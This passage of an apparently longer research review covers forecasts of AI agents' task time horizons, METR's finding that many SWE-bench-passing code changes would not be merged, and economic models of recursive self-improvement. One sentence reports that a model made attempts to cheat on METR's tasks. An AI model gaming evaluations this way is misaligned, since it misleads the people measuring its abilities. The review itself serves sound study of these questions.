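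In one appendix, they add human researchers to the model using a Cobb-Douglas function. Halving compute growth alone then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They cite an essay by Ho and Whitfill for a weight of 0.67 on labour, but the essay gives that weight to compute. Correcting this error moves the result only slightly closer to 50%. A larger limitation is that the appendix adds only human labour, while AI labour could grow much faster.

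Another appendix allows for diminishing returns to training compute, which fit the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. With diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two.

That calculation depends on how OpenAI divides its compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of the total, following an Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending. This makes research compute nine times training compute. Whitfill and Wu had set it at one third of training compute, also based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, so the two ratios differ by a factor of 27. The newer figure supports the commenter's suspicion that much of OpenAI's reported "training" was really experimentation.

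The main forecast requires the ratio to stay constant but doesn't depend on which ratio is right. The authors suggest that it would also hold if research and training compute grew at different rates, as long as the ratio between them was close to r. With r near 1, that means a roughly equal split, which is far from both nine to one and one to three.

### How the forecast stands in late 2026

AI agents have improved faster than either line in the forecast. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to calculate a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but only 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on the October version of METR's data file, gives a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026)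 calculated that the old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview was close to that about eight months early.

Since then the measurements have become much less informative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, last updated in May, warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with its existing tasks. By November, the title of a post by METR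 staff members Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the models as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Compute growth has not slowed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In a November entry in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year and Anthropic's at fourfold. The forecast's central prediction remains untested because the slowdown it predicts begins only around 2028.

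But the assumption of a constant relationship between compute and the time horizon already looks doubtful. In the paper's data for OpenAI, both grew at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. Metavert's latest figure has the time horizon doubling every 129 days since 2023, which is sevenfold growth a year. If spending tripled each year, compute could have kept up only if the amount a dollar buys more than doubled annually, much faster than hardware usually improves. The comparison is rough because the spending figures cover all compute, not only research and training. One proposed explanation is that companies moved compute into reinforcement learning, which would speed up progress for a while and then stop helping once it took a large share of the budget. If that is right, the old relationship could return.

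Even so, the date of 2033 for one-month tasks now looks much too late. If a month is 167 working hours, an agent with a 17-hour time horizon needs just over three more doublings. That would take until mid-2027 at the recent pace, or early 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The projected slowdown would delay this little, since agents would get there before it began or just as it did. Doing one-month tasks with 80% reliability is further off. Mythos Preview's time horizon at that reliability was about three hours, nearly six doublings short of a month. Those doublings would take until spring 2028 at the recent pace and the second half of 2029 at the old one, so a slowdown from 2028 could still cause considerable delay.

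## 2026: benchmark scores, real software work and the economics of self-improving AI

A time horizon depends on what counts as success. An automatic test can check that new code works, but the people who run a software project also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else. In March 2026, Whitfill, Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush compared the two standards in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*.

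### Passing the tests and passing review

They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. Each problem is an issue that a programmer once fixed with a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers either merge into the main code or send back. An AI agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. An automated grader then tests the result.

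For the study, four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 changes that four Claude models and GPT-5 had written for 95 of the problems. The main analysis covers the 265 changes that had passed the grader and treats every change that failed it as rejected. The maintainers reviewed the other 31 to check that assumption, and found that the grader had failed valid work on only one of 27 problems.

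The maintainers reviewed each change without being told who had written it. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and the researchers asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI agents.

Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so the maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model as good as the original programmers would score 100%.

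After adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the grader (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the grader and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The paper describes roughly half of the passing changes as unfit to merge.

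The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 human changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

Some changes were rejected for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more changes rejected for not working properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

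The evidence that real usefulness is also improving more slowly is much weaker. The maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 points a year less than the grader's (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available when released, the difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the grader's.

An appendix to the METR study converts the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the grader's results, but about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks. According to Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, 455 of the 500 problems take a human less than an hour. There is no mention in the appendix of the adjustment for strict reviewers. Without it, even the original programmers would succeed only 68% of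 the time, so some of the difference may come from the reviewers.

Whitfill and his coauthors don't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a change after comments, so the study isn't a fair contest between AI and humans. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The coauthors consider benchmarks one piece of evidence among several. They suggest that the gap makes it slightly less surprising that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools in an earlier METR study.

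### Newer models

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the study mixed flagship models with cheaper ones and stopped at Claude Sonnet 4.5, just before what many users considered a clear jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Mixing the models affects only the trend. The lack of newer models is a more serious problem for anyone applying the results to current agents, and the study had already listed it as a limitation. METR's *Notes* page, with entries up to 16 November 2026, has no repeat of the study with newer models.

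The grader is now of little use for measuring those models. On Vals AI's figures, Claude Opus 5 passes about 97% of SWE-bench Verified, and Vals AI has archived the benchmark. Models still have room to improve on stricter tests. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied at 34.7% on its Senior SWE-Bench, which counts only what it calls "tasteful" solutions. Each model solved 33 tasks this way on its first try, but 55 tasks were solved by at least one of the three. That supports the authors' caution about judging agents by a single attempt. But the tasks may be harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the low scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the taste requirement.

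*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) examined pull requests meant to make software faster and found that real projects merged 54.4% of those from agents and 73.3% of those from humans. The agents' merge rate was therefore about three quarters of the human rate, compared with a little under 60% for the grader-approved changes in the METR study. Agents were clearly behind humans in both studies, but the two ratios aren't directly comparable, because people using agents on real projects can choose what to submit and revise it after review.

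### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Whitfill returned to the feedback loop in July, in a paper by nine economists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the loop must be for AI progress to accelerate by itself, and compares this with its current strength. Tom Cunningham of METR led the work. The other eight, including Whitfill, Wu, Phil Trammell and Basil Halperin, contributed equally, so it is impossible to tell which parts are Whitfill's. The September version lists him at METR and the Elasticity Institute, to which all nine authors belong, but not at MIT, which suggests that he has left or paused his doctorate.

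"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning, as Cunningham documented in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (June 2026). Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for full automation or runaway growth. The paper is instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

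The main condition multiplies three responses:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic quality) > 1

The first is the returns to research from Ho and Whitfill's essay. All three are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If their product is above 1, an improvement in algorithms produces enough extra research to make the next improvement come sooner.

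The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It defines capability as the exponential of the index, so each extra point represents the same proportional gain. From the relationship between ECI scores and training compute, it estimates the response of capability to algorithmic quality at about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic quality adds about seven points. It sets r at 1 because algorithmic quality and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The response of research effort to capability must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Seven points then roughly triple research effort, which is just enough to deliver the next tripling of algorithmic quality as quickly as the last.

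The authors estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% a point, based on a fourfold productivity gain spread over 16 points. Anthropic's models gained those 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's staff reported the fourfold gain in a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the authors think it is very likely too high.

Even if the survey is accurate, the figure overstates the gain in research effort, because experiments don't become cheaper when staff work faster. With the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill gave labour, making labour four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

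However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have been about 17% a point, which is above the threshold. The authors expect the response to keep rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists estimates of how fast algorithmic quality improves that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and its calculation uses threefold. If research inputs keep growing threefold a year, a slower rate of improvement raises the threshold and a faster one lowers it:

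| Yearly growth in algorithmic quality | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (frontier-sized training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% would be enough but 3% would not. Research inputs may also have grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The paper's finding that the loop is still too weak is therefore plausible but fragile. In a note for METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming, so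 they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What changed from the 2025 papers

In the earlier paper, Whitfill and Wu tried to predict a whole explosion from σ. The new condition describes only the present, so it doesn't require σ, but σ determines how quickly the loop weakens as AI labour grows and experiments become the scarce input. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fell on opposite sides of 1, and Cunningham and colleagues call them "inconclusive".

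They also suggest cheaper ways to measure σ than the randomised trials Whitfill proposed in 2025. One is to use AI agents instead of people in the trials. Another is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. They still list field experiments inside AI companies as future work.

A second method for estimating the response of research effort multiplies two numbers: the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and a measure of the extent to which better AI can replace more copies of it. The authors put this measure at 0.15–0.3, based on older studies. If r is 1, reaching the threshold then requires at least half of all research spending to go on running AI researchers. That is impossible if experiments always take two thirds of the budget, as in the Cobb-Douglas calculation by Ho and Whitfill. Companies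 have not published the share they spend on running AI researchers, so it is prominent among the data the authors ask them to release.

Other parts of the paper relax assumptions in Whitfill's earlier work:

- **Training compute.** The slowdown forecast assumed that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. But research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. In the extreme case, once algorithms outgrow the available compute, improving them further achieves nothing. The authors reply that researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing, and would look for different ones if it stopped.
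- **Different kinds of algorithm.** Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall.
- **Narrow abilities.** AI might get much better at tasks with an automatic score, including parts of AI research, without improving as much at other work. The METR study found a gap of this sort within programming itself.
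- **Hardware.** Better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips and data. The paper takes this loop from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, whose simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of work in other sectors. Cunningham and colleagues leave the loop out of their calculation because it is slower. Including it would lower the 15% threshold.

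In the 2025 models, software progress directly increased the number of AI researchers. In the new paper, it mainly makes them more capable, and an appendix treats cheaper copies as a separate loop that could change the outcome. The evidence for that loop is currently discouraging. In a METR test on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements. But this was only one task, and results from a task with easily exhausted improvements may not apply to AI research as a whole.

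### How others use Whitfill's results

The most prominent use of Whitfill's work so far is in a September 2026 policy paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which cites four works that Whitfill co-wrote. In it, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should prepare now for an intelligence explosion. Its authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Tom Davidson.

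Their main evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion is the essay by Ho and Whitfill, from which they take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. In the supplement, they average over the three fields in the essay, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β (which equals 1 − φ) of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months.

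This calculation uses the difference between λ and β, but Ho and Whitfill trusted the ratio more and considered a λ above 1 unrealistic. If λ is 0.8 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 28 months instead of 17. That is still fast, but it shows how much the date depends on numbers that the essay itself presents as doubtful.

A bigger problem is that neither Chan and colleagues' paper nor its supplement mentions the essay's estimate of r from OpenAI's own staff and compute, which was 0.95, just below the threshold. They also omit the essay's correction for fixed compute, which divides every estimate by three and puts all of them below 1.

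Without the correction, readers would not learn that the same essay contains a lower estimate from a leading AI company, or that its authors thought the higher ones needed such a large reduction. There is still a reasonable case for omitting it, since it assumes Cobb-Douglas and the paper discusses compute separately. The supplement also warns that past growth in compute probably inflated the estimates of r, and a note gives their 90% ranges, two of which extend below 1.

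Chan and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's paper more carefully. They write that the limited data suggest an explosion is impossible if experiments need ever more compute as the largest models grow, and that nobody knows whether experiments need this. This summary keeps Whitfill and Wu's central condition but omits the weakness of the near-frontier estimate behind it. Chan and colleagues also cite the METR code review study as evidence that benchmark success may not make people more productive in practice. The study is relevant, but it measured whether maintainers would accept code, not productivity.

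Other researchers have used the compute argument mainly to acknowledge the limits of their own models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiments could hold back AI progress, then sets it aside to study when AI labour can replace human labour.

The data requests in the economics paper have also reached the policy debate. Chan and colleagues cite the paper when they propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Whitfill and his coauthors have had to estimate these figures from news reports and job advertisements.
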